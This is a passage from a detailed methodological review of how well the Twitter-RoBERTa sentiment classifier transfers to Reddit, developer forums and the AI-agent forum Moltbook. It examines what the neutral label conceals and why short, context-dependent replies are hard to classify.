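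Old vocabulary doesn't explain the rest of the loss very well, because XLM-T also predates ChatGPT and scored higher. One likely reason is that Koonchanok and colleagues had left some tweets in other languages in the collection. They may also have understood "neutral" differently from the SemEval annotators.

Twitter-RoBERTa also labeled more tweets positive and fewer negative than the human coders did, and about the same share neutral. This skew may be partly due to its training data, in which positive tweets outnumber negative ones by 2.5 to 1.

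### Everyday Reddit posts

Sharma and Sirts ran one of the few direct tests of Twitter-RoBERTa on Reddit, as part of a study of how people with depression write about different topics. They used an existing collection of Reddit posts from 2006 to 2017 and selected 1,316 users who said they had been diagnosed with depression and 1,316 who did not. The collection already excluded posts about mental health, so the texts are mostly about pets, games, elections, relationships and other everyday subjects.

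Before choosing a classifier, the first author labelled 200 random posts. VADER matched her labels on 69% of them and Twitter-RoBERTa on 66%. The difference is about six posts, and with a sample this size, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points either way. She was the only coder, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with her.

The two tools made different mistakes, according to the paper's appendix:

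| Class | Twitter-RoBERTa precision | Twitter-RoBERTa recall | VADER precision | VADER recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Neutral | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Positive | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Sharma and Sirts chose Twitter-RoBERTa despite its lower accuracy. They report that VADER more often confused positive posts with negative ones, which they considered a more serious error than Twitter-RoBERTa's tendency to label both as neutral. That ranking of errors is sensible for their purpose because they compared topics by the share of positive posts minus the share of negative posts, and calling a negative post positive distorts that difference twice as much as calling it neutral.

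The table does not fit this description. A model that overuses the neutral label should have high recall and low precision for neutral posts, but Twitter-RoBERTa has the reverse.

Approximate counts can be worked out from the table. Accuracy is the average of the three recall values, weighted by class size. Since both tools labelled the same posts, their two accuracies together imply that about 60 posts were negative, 75 neutral and 65 positive. For each class, dividing a tool's number of correct labels by its precision gives the number of times it used that label. Twitter-RoBERTa labelled about 90 posts negative and only about 40 neutral, while VADER overused neutral, applying it to close to 100 posts.

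The reason for choosing Twitter-RoBERTa has the same problem. The model mislabelled nearly 30 positive and negative posts, but only about five of its neutral labels were wrong, so it must have confused positive with negative in more than 20 posts. The same calculation gives about 18 for VADER.

Both inconsistencies would disappear if the table had the two tools' columns swapped, and Twitter-RoBERTa would then be the more accurate tool, at 69%. This is only a guess, but it matters to anyone citing the study. According to the printed table, the model labels about 45% of posts negative when the true share is about 30%. With the columns exchanged, it would label too few posts negative, which is the error Sharma and Sirts warn about.

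This also makes their main finding harder to interpret. The depression group had more negative posts than the control group, as expected, but also more positive ones. The pattern came from the 72% of posts without any emotion words, and Sharma and Sirts conclude that the model picks up tone that a word list misses. That may be true, but if the printed table is right, the model also labels about half of all neutral posts positive or negative, and some of the extra emotion could come from there.

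Both tools have a macro recall of 0.68, so this result holds whichever column belongs to which tool. That is about six points below Twitter-RoBERTa's score on SemEval and slightly above its score on the ChatGPT tweets. Moving to another platform does not necessarily reduce recall more than moving to a new subject on the same platform.

### Other tests on Reddit and similar forums

The much larger drop in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, from an average reported F1 of 0.74 to 0.41 on Reddit, needs some qualification. The team collected comments from ten subreddits about Asian countries, including r/india, r/china and r/nepal, where much of the discussion is political. They used three popular classifiers, including the newer Twitter-RoBERTa, to pick 1,000 comments with roughly equal numbers in each class. Four students then labelled the comments.

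Length can't explain the drop, since the comments averaged 21 words and the benchmark tweets 22. The team suggests slang, sarcasm and dependence on context instead, but did not test these explanations separately. The students agreed only modestly with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two coders, was 0.46. Disagreement at this level keeps any model from scoring very well against their labels.

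The two averages are also hard to compare directly, because about 60% of the 500 models had no reported score and the other models' scores came from many different datasets. Some of the models are for specialised subjects or other languages, including a popular German one. The 0.41 average is therefore a good reason not to trust a model just because it is popular, but it is not an estimate for Twitter-RoBERTa, which may have done much better.

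The model also did well on Moltbook, with 84% accuracy. Moltbook is structured like Reddit, but AI agents write its posts. More tests on human subreddits would help, and some labelled data already exists. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) compares GPT models with the traditional tools VADER and TextBlob on 1,199 Reddit posts and 2,500 comments, which two of the researchers labelled by hand. It does not test a classifier trained on tweets.

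A related task, assigning mental-health labels, shows that training on Reddit text can help a model on Reddit without helping it elsewhere. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested four transformer models on 6,257 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset and 2,883 tweets. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a text that belongs in a category above one that does not, fell by about 29% to 40% (0.5 is chance). The smallest drop was on Reddit, for a model already trained on GoEmotions, so that was hardly a fair test. On the tweets, its AUC fell as much as the other models' did.

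### Developer text, within and across platforms

The most systematic evidence comes from software engineering, because researchers there have labelled text from several sites and can train a model on text from one site and test it on text from another. Obaidi, Holm and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Limitations of Combining Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting*, using ordinary RoBERTa, which has had no extra training on tweets. Their results can't be applied directly to Twitter-RoBERTa, but they show how changing platforms affects the same kind of model.

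The five datasets each contain between 341 and 7,122 texts. Four come from GitHub, where developers share code; Jira, where teams track tasks and faults; Stack Overflow; and reviews of mobile apps. The fifth, called API, also comes from Stack Overflow but contains only sentences about programming interfaces. The table shows accuracy, with training datasets in rows and test datasets in columns. The last row shows the accuracy from giving every text the most common label.

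| Trained on | GitHub | Jira | Stack Overflow | API | App reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Jira | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| API | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Commonest label only | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

RoBERTa was about 90% accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 85% when it was tested on a different one. A model can sometimes transfer quite well. RoBERTa trained on GitHub scored only five points lower on Stack Overflow than RoBERTa trained on Stack Overflow itself. But when it was trained on Jira and tested on app reviews, it was less accurate than labeling every review positive.

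Some seemingly good accuracies in the table are about what a model would get by labelling everything neutral. An accuracy of 0.70 on the API data is barely better than that, since 69% of the sentences are neutral. The model trained on Stack Overflow gets 0.76 on Jira, where labelling everything neutral would get 0.77. Likewise, in a technical subreddit where most comments are neutral, a classifier could have decent accuracy and still be almost useless for finding the few that express any feeling.

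The API results also show that labelling matters. The model trained on API sentences scored 0.73 on Stack Overflow, well below the 0.85 of the model trained on GitHub, even though the API sentences also come from Stack Overflow. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that labelling is one reason. The GitHub and Stack Overflow annotators first chose an emotion for each text, and the researchers converted these emotions to positive, negative or neutral. The API annotators followed no emotion model and focused on the opinion in each sentence. This looks like a change in P(y|x) caused by the annotators rather than the platform, although the GitHub set is also larger and covers more subjects.

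Combining models did not solve the problem. A majority vote among three classifiers gained a point or two on most familiar datasets, but on unfamiliar ones it was usually no better than the best of the three, which a researcher cannot identify without labelled data.

Sentiment models can score poorly on some forums even when the training and test texts come from the same source. In their comparison of ten developer datasets, Obaidi and colleagues trained each machine-learning tool on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. RoBERTa's macro F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96. On the three GitHub datasets, it was 0.93, 0.72 and 0.52. The lowest score came from the smallest dataset, which had 585 texts, only 73 of them negative. RoBERTa's accuracy on that dataset was 0.72, the same as the share of neutral texts.

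Knowing that a text comes from GitHub therefore does little to help a researcher predict how well a classifier will do. The same is probably true of Reddit, where communities differ at least as much. Even among the developer sites, annotators found thanks in 58% of Jira comments but only 3% of code reviews.

### How far a score carries

Twitter-RoBERTa has usually done worse on other test sets than on its benchmark, but the size of the drop is hard to explain because each new test set has different coders as well as different texts. For example, macro recall falls from 73.7 on SemEval to 65.9 on tweets about ChatGPT. Some of that drop may come from new words and subjects, and some from coders drawing the boundary of neutral differently. To separate the two causes, one team would have to label tweets and Reddit comments together, under the same instructions and without knowing which were which.

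For someone who only wants to use the labels, the variation between collections matters more than the cause. A loss of six points in one collection does not justify subtracting six points in another, and a good result on Moltbook is not evidence of how well the model performs on r/india. The direction of the errors may also change. The model found too few negative tweets about ChatGPT, while the printed figures for Sharma and Sirts's Reddit posts imply that it found too many negative posts there. A researcher who wants to know how the model performs on a particular subreddit needs labelled comments from that subreddit, preferably from the same years as the study.

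## What the neutral label contains

People and models use the neutral label for texts that fit neither the positive nor the negative label, and it is the largest class on many forums. It covers at least six kinds of text, several of which can hide a strong opinion, so a finding that 60% of comments were neutral does not show that most people did not care much. The examples below are invented replies in the thread about the bus timetable.

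| Kind of text | Invented comment | Why it may get the neutral label |
|---|---|---|
| Fact or question | "The 14 now leaves at ten past. What about Sundays?" | It expresses no feeling |
| Mixed feelings | "The new buses are lovely and the new times are a disgrace." | Praise and complaint offset each other |
| Weak feeling | "It's fine, I suppose." | The feeling is too slight to count |
| Raters disagree | "Well, that is certainly a timetable." | Positive and negative votes average out |
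| Raters cannot judge | "That's what happened with the 9 as well." | Nobody can tell what happened to the 9 without the parent comment |
| Model scores are nearly level | "The 14 did a full Houdini, 10/10." | Neutral has a tiny lead over the other labels |

Only facts and questions are neutral in the ordinary sense. Someone who writes a mixed comment has both positive and negative feelings about the bus service. The last three rows describe the labelling more than the comment, and one comment can belong in several rows. The neutral labels in the training data already mix these kinds, because SemEval's organisers averaged split votes and GoEmotions raters chose Neutral when they were unsure.

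Many early studies of Twitter had no neutral class and sorted every tweet into positive or negative. Haldenwang and Vornberger (2015), in *Sentiment Uncertainty and Spam in Twitter Streams*, objected that more than half of the tweets in the public stream have no distinct sentiment. A neutral label can cover those tweets, but dataset makers have used it in different ways.

*Hotter and Colder* (2025), a collection of Icelandic blog comments, defines neutral as a lack of strong emotion or a balanced view, so the label covers facts, weak feelings and some mixed feelings. The guidelines for *NepEMO* (2025), a dataset of Nepali Reddit posts, require annotators to label sarcastic posts neutral as well, so even a bitter sarcastic complaint is neutral. In *Hybrid TF-IDF Logistic Regression and MLP Neural Baseline*, Pasha, Muthoharoh and colleagues (2026) reduced 191 emotion labels on Indonesian social-media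 posts to three classes. Their neutral class includes curiosity, confusion and indifference, and so combines interest with lack of interest.

*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) measures what Reddit users think of the people who run their communities. Its instructions reserve the neutral label for comments that seem neutral and those without enough context to judge. One example is a taunt asking another user why they don't go and complain to the mods as usual. It counts as neutral because its negativity isn't directed at the moderators. The label is correct for the study's question, but anyone who reused the labels to measure how users treat one another would miss the insult.

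### Relabelling a neutral class

*DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) tested how many neutral texts would stay neutral if people had more labels to choose from. The study used 1,101 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of movie-review sentences that readers had rated on a five-point scale. Researchers usually treat the middle of that scale as neutral. Five crowd workers relabelled each sentence as positive, negative, mixed or without sentiment, and a label needed three of the five votes.

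| New label | Originally negative | Originally neutral | Originally positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 359 | 57 | 5 |
| No sentiment | 8 | 44 | 23 |
| Positive | 2 | 64 | 367 |
| Mixed | 35 | 39 | 34 |
| No majority | 24 | 25 | 15 |
| **Total** | 428 | 229 | 444 |

Only 44 of the 229 neutral sentences (19%) kept their label, compared with 84% of the negative and 83% of the positive ones. The workers found 39 of the neutral sentences mixed and could not agree on another 25. Potts and colleagues conclude that the middle of a rating scale does not clearly separate neutrality from mixed and uncertain sentiment.

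The table supports them, but the largest group is the 121 sentences that workers labelled positive or negative. One likely reason is that the new options did not include weak sentiment. A worker who found a sentence slightly favourable could no longer choose the middle of a scale and had to call it positive or say it expressed no sentiment. Movie reviews are also written to judge films. A neutral class from Reddit probably contains more plain facts and questions, so the 19% is not an estimate for Reddit.

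Models often do worst on the neutral class, and the relabelling suggests why. Potts and colleagues first trained a RoBERTa classifier on older review data. Its F1 on the Treebank's test sentences was 89 for positive, 84 for negative and only 44 for neutral. They then labelled sentences from Yelp, a business review site, with the new options and added them to the training data for a second classifier. On test sentences labelled with the new options, its F1 was about 80 for positive and negative and 84 for neutral. On the Treebank's neutral sentences, it was almost unchanged at 45.

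A classifier can therefore learn a neutral class quite well if the class has a single meaning. However, some of the improvement comes from leaving hard cases out of the new test set. It excludes mixed sentences and sentences on which fewer than four of the five workers agreed, and both kinds are common in Reddit threads.

Some later datasets label these cases separately. *NaijaSenti* (2022), a collection of Nigerian tweets, has separate labels for neutral, mixed and indeterminate tweets. Annotators use "indeterminate" if they could only guess the sentiment, for example of a proverb or a sarcastic remark without enough context. *Mixed Feelings* (2025) keeps a mixed class for patients' comments on their care. Between 4% and 8% of the sentences in its datasets are mixed. In the patient comments, mixed sentences average 22 tokens, twice as many as neutral ones, because they express two opinions.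 Whole comments are probably mixed more often than single sentences, because praise and complaint may come in separate sentences. The equally recent Icelandic and Nepali datasets still label mixed texts as neutral.

A classifier may also label far more texts neutral than people would. In *What Users Think of Generative AI*, human coders labelled 41 of the 279 app reviews neutral, while the RoBERTa classifier labelled 89 neutral. Its F1 of 0.54 for that class implies that about 35 of the 89 were right. The coders had labelled the other 54 or so positive or negative, some only mildly so. The printed results for Sharma and Sirts's Reddit posts imply that Twitter-RoBERTa labelled too few of them neutral, so researchers can't assume that the error always goes the same way.

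### The scores behind the label

The model's three softmax scores contain more information than its label. Here are invented scores for three comments from the thread:

| Comment | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Label | Positive − negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 14 now leaves at ten past." | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | Neutral | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| "The 14 did a full Houdini, 10/10." | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | Neutral | 0.02 | 1.00 |
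| "The new buses are lovely and the new times are a disgrace." | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.48 | Positive | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The comment about the departure time and the Houdini joke both get the neutral label, although neutral leads by 0.94 in one and by 0.03 in the other. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one, as some researchers do to keep more of the model's output, does not separate them either, because the result is close to zero for both. It is also close to zero for the mixed comment, which the model labels positive by a margin of 0.01.

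Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread. Dividing it by its largest possible value, which is ln 3 for three labels, gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

H is 0 when one label has all the weight and 1 when each label has a third. For the departure time, the neutral score contributes 0.96 × 0.041 = 0.039 to the sum, and each of the other two contributes 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.078. Dividing the total of 0.196 by ln 3, or 1.099, gives 0.18. The Houdini joke's three contributions are 0.363, 0.368 and 0.366, so its entropy is 0.998.

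*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of labelled images, applies the same formula to human votes, using the share of annotators who chose each category. Suppose three annotators found the invented tweet "Love the new timetable, I needed the exercise" negative and two found it positive. SemEval's averaging would label it neutral, just as if all five had voted neutral, but the entropy of the votes would be 0.61 instead of 0.

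High entropy means that no label stands out, but it doesn't identify the cause. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers interpret the same scores in two ways. Some take them as the model's confidence, so that labels with a score of 0.9 should be right nine times out of ten. Others take them as a forecast of how people would vote, so that a score of 0.33 means that a third of annotators would choose that label. Similar scores across the labels for the Houdini joke could therefore mean that readers would disagree about it. They could also mean that the joke is unlike anything in the training data and the prediction is worthless, in which case two bus passengers might still readily agree that it is a complaint.

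Baan and colleagues recommend measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because ordinary training does not reward a model for representing its own possible errors. A model can learn how people's votes vary, but only if the training data record that variation, and Twitter-RoBERTa was trained on one final label per tweet. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tries to separate the two on GoEmotions by sampling many sets of model weights instead of training one. If every set gives the labels similar scores, the text itself is probably ambiguous. If each set gives one label a high score but that label differs between sets, the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

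Across 23 emotions, those with more of the first type of uncertainty also had more disagreement among annotators. The confidence interval for this correlation is about 0.1 to 0.8, so the link could be weak or strong. It also applies to whole emotion categories, not single comments. A researcher who downloads Twitter-RoBERTa gets only one set of weights, so they cannot make this comparison.

A near-zero difference also doesn't show whether a text expresses no feelings or opposing ones. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, discuss a similar problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They call a pair of sentences a true neutral if annotators have no strong reason to choose either definite answer, and a conflicting neutral if annotators have strong reasons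 for both.

In experiments by Nighojkar and colleagues, five models learned to tell high-agreement neutrals from low-agreement ones better than they learned a scheme that put every disputed pair in one "disagreement" class. This evidence is indirect, because nobody had asked the annotators for their reasons. Nighojkar and colleagues also object to treating neutral as the midpoint between two extremes, which is what coding sentiment as −1, 0 and +1 does.

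Entropy also fails to flag errors that a model makes with confidence. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) ran the newer Twitter-RoBERTa on 5,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. The model classified 82.2% of them correctly. It was right on only 41.3% of the 700 reviews where its highest score was below 0.6, compared with 88.9% of the other 4,300. A low top score is therefore a useful warning, but Shroff chose the 0.6 cutoff on the same reviews, which probably makes it look more effective than it is.

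The same figures imply about 410 errors below the cutoff and 480 above it, so more than half of the mistakes had a fairly confident score. None of the reviews had a neutral gold label, so the test can't show how often a confident neutral label is right, which is what matters most for a forum where the model labels most comments neutral.

Shroff also used two language models to explain the 700 low-scoring reviews. One found sarcasm, hedging, negation or conflicting opinions in 99% of them, and the other in 83%. This fits the idea that the texts are ambiguous, but Shroff did not run the language models on the high-scoring reviews, where they might have found these features just as often.

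### Hostility with a neutral score

People can be hostile in mild or even friendly words, as in the invented reply "Reading is hard, sweetie. You'll get there." In *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*, Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues (2021) used VADER, the word-list tool, to measure the sentiment of about 43,000 reader comments on opinion articles in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. At least three annotators had judged whether each comment was healthy (roughly, in good faith and inviting discussion) and whether it was hostile, condescending, sarcastic or unhealthy in some other way. The table gives the mean VADER score for each label, on a scale from −1 to +1.

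| Label | Comments | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,130 | −0.176 |
| Antagonising | 2,066 | −0.104 |
| Unfair generalisation | 890 | −0.091 |
| Generalisation | 944 | −0.086 |
| Dismissive | 1,364 | −0.081 |
| Condescending | 2,434 | −0.035 |
| Healthy | 41,040 | +0.036 |
| Sarcastic | 1,897 | +0.101 |

Gilda and colleagues treat scores between −0.05 and +0.05 as neutral. By that standard, condescending and healthy comments are both neutral on average, and sarcastic comments are more positive than healthy ones. In one sarcastic example, the commenter urges another reader to comment again because a few right-wing buzzwords are still unused. Gilda and colleagues suggest that sarcasm often has a positive tone that distracts from its meaning, and that flowery words can disguise condescension.

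The averages don't show how many condescending comments would get the neutral label. If half of them scored −0.57 and the other half +0.50, the mean would still be −0.035, but none would be neutral. The annotators also had trouble agreeing on these labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 for condescension and 0.34 for sarcasm. They judged each comment without the article or the other comments.

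VADER is also simpler than a transformer, which could learn from the whole phrase that "You'll get there" is not encouragement. Shroff tested the newer Twitter-RoBERTa on 867 sarcastic tweets and 2,601 others. The model's highest score averaged 0.741 on the sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on the rest. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Shroff takes it as a sign that the model's scores reflect uncertainty about irony.

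The difference is also very small. The scores vary by about 0.17 around each average, and the reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen sarcastic tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen other tweet about 45% of the time. A researcher could not find sarcastic comments by looking for low scores. The tweets had no sentiment labels, so Shroff could not measure how many sarcastic ones the model got wrong, and the paper does not report how many it labelled neutral. VADER's result for condescension may or may not hold for Twitter-RoBERTa, and the only way to find out is to run the model on comments that people have labelled for both.

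*TalkDown* (2019), a dataset of condescending comments from Reddit, is based on the observation that condescension is often impossible to detect in an isolated comment. For example, "You'll get there" is kind when said to someone learning to drive a bus, but insulting when said to someone who has just complained about a timetable. A better classifier would have the same difficulty if it still received one comment at a time.

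Some patronising texts have no hostile intent for a classifier to detect. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) describes such language as often unconscious and not openly aggressive. In its example, a businessman appeals to families with money to spare to "adopt" poor families and help them out of poverty. The tone is warm, but the text still casts one group as the saviours of another. *#ContextMatters* (2021), which studied tweets about women in politics, similarly found that Perspective API, a tool for detecting abuse, was not suited to finding slights against members of marginalised groups, because many of them use positive language.

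The share of comments labelled neutral therefore cannot show that a discussion was civil. Researchers who care about civility usually measure it separately. Oded ran a toxicity classifier over the Israel-Gaza comments as well as the sentiment and stance models, and *Hotter and Colder* annotated toxicity as its own task. A toxicity classifier that recognises only open abuse cannot show that a discussion was civil either.

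### Answers, corrections and warnings

A neutral label can also conceal a comment's usefulness. Consider four more invented replies to the bus thread:

- "The night bus goes from the library now." (an answer)
- "That's the timetable for last year." (a correction)
- "The ticket machine on Mill Street keeps your card." (a warning)
- "I don't take the bus." (indifference)

A sentiment classifier would probably label all four comments neutral, which would be a fair description of their tone. But the first three could save someone a long walk, a missed bus or a bank card, and their authors took the trouble to write them. If a researcher codes neutral as 0 and averages the scores, each of these three moves the thread's score towards zero as much as the fourth, from the person who doesn't take the bus. A subreddit whose members start answering one another's questions may therefore appear to have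 lost interest.

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), a study of 70,000 customer-support conversations, argues that companies have long treated tone as a measure of customers' preferences without anyone showing that it is one. A more accurate classifier would measure tone better, but it would not show that tone reflects preferences. Someone who writes "OK, I'll try that" may have received excellent help or may have given up.

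Because the label does not distinguish these cases, researchers often choose an interpretation themselves. Several studies of Moltbook, the Reddit-like forum for AI agents, do this. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) applied a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions, found that neutral was by far the most common label, and concluded that the agents' interactions are mostly emotionally neutral. Given that training data, some of the neutral labels may only mean that a text resembles those the raters were unsure about.

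In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) report that 1,660 of 3,050 posts were neutral, which they interpret as objective information sharing. They also report that 2,673 of 5,839 comments were neutral and only 318 negative, and they describe the forum as a "highly constructive, task-oriented community". The counts fit that description, but they would also fit a forum full of bland remarks. An AI agent carried out the sentiment analysis, and the paper reports no check of its labels against human ones.

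*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) is more careful. It found 64.65% of posts neutral and excluded neutral texts when judging whether particular terms appeared in a positive or negative light. This avoids reading too much into neutral texts, but it leaves almost two thirds of the posts out of that analysis.

### Neutral replies on Moltbook

The main conclusion of the largest of these studies depends on the neutral label. Ben chaabane and colleagues examined whether negativity spreads among AI agents as it can among people. They analysed 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from 27 January to 6 May 2026. They expected replies to move away from negativity because developers train language models to be polite and helpful.

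They chose their classifier with more care than most, comparing four models on their 300 hand-checked Moltbook records:

| Model | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-RoBERTa (newer version) | 0.840 | 0.759 | 0.839 |
| Multilingual Twitter model | 0.623 | 0.434 | 0.624 |
| ModernBERT sentiment model | 0.560 | 0.340 | 0.556 |
| Multilingual BERT sentiment model | 0.390 | 0.107 | 0.337 |

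Twitter-RoBERTa was clearly the best of the four ready-made sentiment models, and a team that skipped this test could easily have ended up with a much worse one. The paper doesn't report scores for each class, however, so readers can't tell how many of the model's neutral labels were right.

The result may not carry over to human Reddit comments, because language models wrote the texts. Shroff had two small language models paraphrase the 5,000 Yelp reviews while keeping their sentiment, and Twitter-RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.0% on one set of paraphrases and 86.0% on the other. Shroff attributes the increase to paraphrasing, which removes odd formatting and personal idioms and leaves more typical expressions of sentiment. If so, a forum written entirely by AI agents is easier for the classifier than one written by people.

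Across the whole forum, the model labelled 79.80% of posts and 53.80% of comments neutral. It labelled 19.61% of comments negative, compared with about 5% in Ting and colleagues' sample. Both the samples and the tools differ, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone, but the description "highly constructive" would have been harder to justify with the larger figure.

Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. Ben chaabane and colleagues then paired each reply with its parent and counted how often each combination of labels occurred. The last column of the table shows their baseline, which they made by shuffling the reply labels at random. Shuffling keeps the total number of negative, neutral and positive replies but breaks any connection with the parents.

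| Label of the reply | After a negative parent | After a neutral parent | After a positive parent | After a negative parent, reply labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.67% | 17.37% | 11.34% | 19.56% |
| Neutral | 53.36% | 55.64% | 43.58% | 53.74% |
| Positive | 16.97% | 27.00% | 45.08% | 26.70% |

Neutral replies to a negative parent are 1.8 times as common as negative replies. Ben Chaabane and colleagues call this neutralisation. They conclude that the agents absorb negativity instead of passing it on, and that networks of such agents may be less emotionally contagious than human ones.

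The team's own baseline does not support the claim that negative parents cause neutral replies. If they did, neutral replies should be more common after negative parents than under random shuffling, but they are slightly less common (53.36% against 53.74%). They are also less common after negative parents than after neutral ones. The neutral share after negative parents is about the same as the share among all Moltbook comments. The team had predicted that more than half of the replies to negative parents would be neutral, but that would have been true even if parents had no influence on replies.

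The balance between the other two labels does change. Negative replies are about ten percentage points (50%) more common than in the shuffled data, and positive replies are about ten points less common, so negativity persists in replies more than it would by chance. Van Wesemael and colleagues found the same kind of resemblance between human comments and their parents on r/Belgium. The agents therefore look rather like people in this respect, though shared subject matter could again explain part of the match.

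The paper does report that negative persistence is 10.11 points above the shuffled figure. It uses this to show that the pairing of parents and replies matters, but still describes neutralisation as the main pattern. Another check removes the most active tenth of agents, which lowers the share of negative replies to negative parents to 23.46%. A small number of busy agents may therefore be responsible for much of the persistence, but there is no shuffled baseline for the remaining agents against which to compare the lower figure.

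Two other results need to be read against the overall label shares. The study finds that negative parents get positive replies 1.50 times as often as positive parents get negative ones. But positive replies are more common than negative ones throughout the forum, so the ratio would be about 1.36 even if parents had no influence. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that discussions turn positive more easily than they turn negative. The study also finds that discussions become more neutral as they go deeper, with neutral labels rising from 52.75% of first replies to 60.92% of later ones. This rise comes from a fall in the positive share, from 27.69% to 19.17%, while the negative share stays at about 20%.

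The neutral posts also keep the daily average close to zero almost regardless of what happens, because about four posts in five are coded as 0. On the most negative tenth of days, the average was −0.079, compared with an overall mean of +0.011. Three days later it had risen only to −0.071, less than a tenth of the way back to the overall mean. Ben chaabane and colleagues count this as partial support for a quick recovery and caution that the worst day came near the end of their data.

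They also caution that a neutral reply is not automatically constructive and may be "helpful, evasive, bland, or simply less affective". If one agent complains that its task keeps failing, the reply "The path in line 3 is wrong" might solve the problem, while "Many factors can affect performance" would not help. Both would probably get the neutral label, so the study would count both as neutralisation.

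## One-word and very short replies

Comments of one or two words, such as "This", "lol", "No", "Source?", "OK" or "Thanks", give a sentiment classifier the least information. People understand these replies by reading the comment above them, but researchers usually leave that comment out of the model's input.

There appears to be no published test of Twitter-RoBERTa on one-word Reddit replies. This section's claims about how the model labels such replies are therefore inferences from how it works, and the experimental evidence comes from other models, longer texts and related tasks.

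### What the model receives

The tokenizer turns "No" into one token and "Source?" into two, and the software adds a marker at each end. "No" has no surrounding words for context, so its scores depend only on what the model has learned about that word.

Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labels for whole tweets, so it can associate a word with the sentiment of the tweets the word appeared in. "Thanks" probably occurred mostly in tweets that annotators found positive, and "no" in many complaints such as "No bus again". There seems to be no published count of how often such words occurred under each label. One-word tweets must have been very rare in the training data, since they seldom name a topic. GoEmotions would not supply the missing examples, because its three-token minimum excludes most replies this short.

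If a dataset contains 5,000 comments that say only "This" and the model labels "This" positive, it labels all of them positive, including those under complaints. Errors on longer comments vary and may partly cancel out, but collecting more data does not reduce an error on "This". The labels are easy to inspect, though, because a researcher can list the hundred most common short replies and run each one through the model once. Variants such as "lol", "LOL" and "lol." need separate checks because they are different inputs.

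People can also interpret the same short reply differently. The Pudding's (2019) analysis of laughter on Reddit cites a 2017 survey in which the youngest participants rejected "lol" as a sign of real laughter and used it for amusement, irony and even passive aggression.

### How the parent changes the meaning

The invented examples below put the same reply under two different parents.

| Reply | One parent | Another parent |
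|---|---|---|
| "No" | "Is it broken?" (good news) | "You should quit." (a refusal) |
| "This" | "The new timetable is a disgrace." (agrees with a complaint) | "The new drivers are lovely." (agrees with praise) |
| "Thanks" | "The night bus goes from the library now." (gratitude) | "Learn to read a timetable." (probably sarcasm) |
| "lol" | "The 14 did a full Houdini, 10/10." (amusement) | "I missed my exam because of the 14." (mockery) |
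| "OK" | "Try the stop on Mill Street." (acceptance) | "You know nothing about buses." (dismissal) |
| "Source?" | "They're adding a Sunday service." (a question) | "Most of these complaints are fake." (a challenge) |

Someone who codes only the tone of the words could reasonably call both "No" replies neutral. The replies differ in the news they give, the writer's stance or how the writer treats the other person, and researchers often want to know these things.

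This puts a limit on accuracy. Suppose coders who can see the parents label 100 "No" replies, and find 50 neutral, 30 negative and 20 positive. A model that receives only the word "No" must give all 100 the same label, so it can be right about 50 at most. For any text x, the highest possible accuracy is the share of its most common gold label:

$$\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

A larger model or better training cannot raise this limit. The model needs more input.

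*Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2019), a survey, observes that context is most useful for short utterances such as "yeah", "okay" and "no". In *DialogueGCN* (2019), a model that used the rest of the conversation correctly recognised an "okay" as frustration, although the word looks neutral by itself. In *Context-Dependent Embedding Utterance Representations for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2023), a classifier labelled "No problem." as neutral in isolation, but as happiness when it also received the preceding turns, in which the other speaker had thanked the writer for a good idea. The researchers chose both examples as illustrations, so they show that classifiers can misread short replies without context, but not how often this happens.

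### How common short replies are

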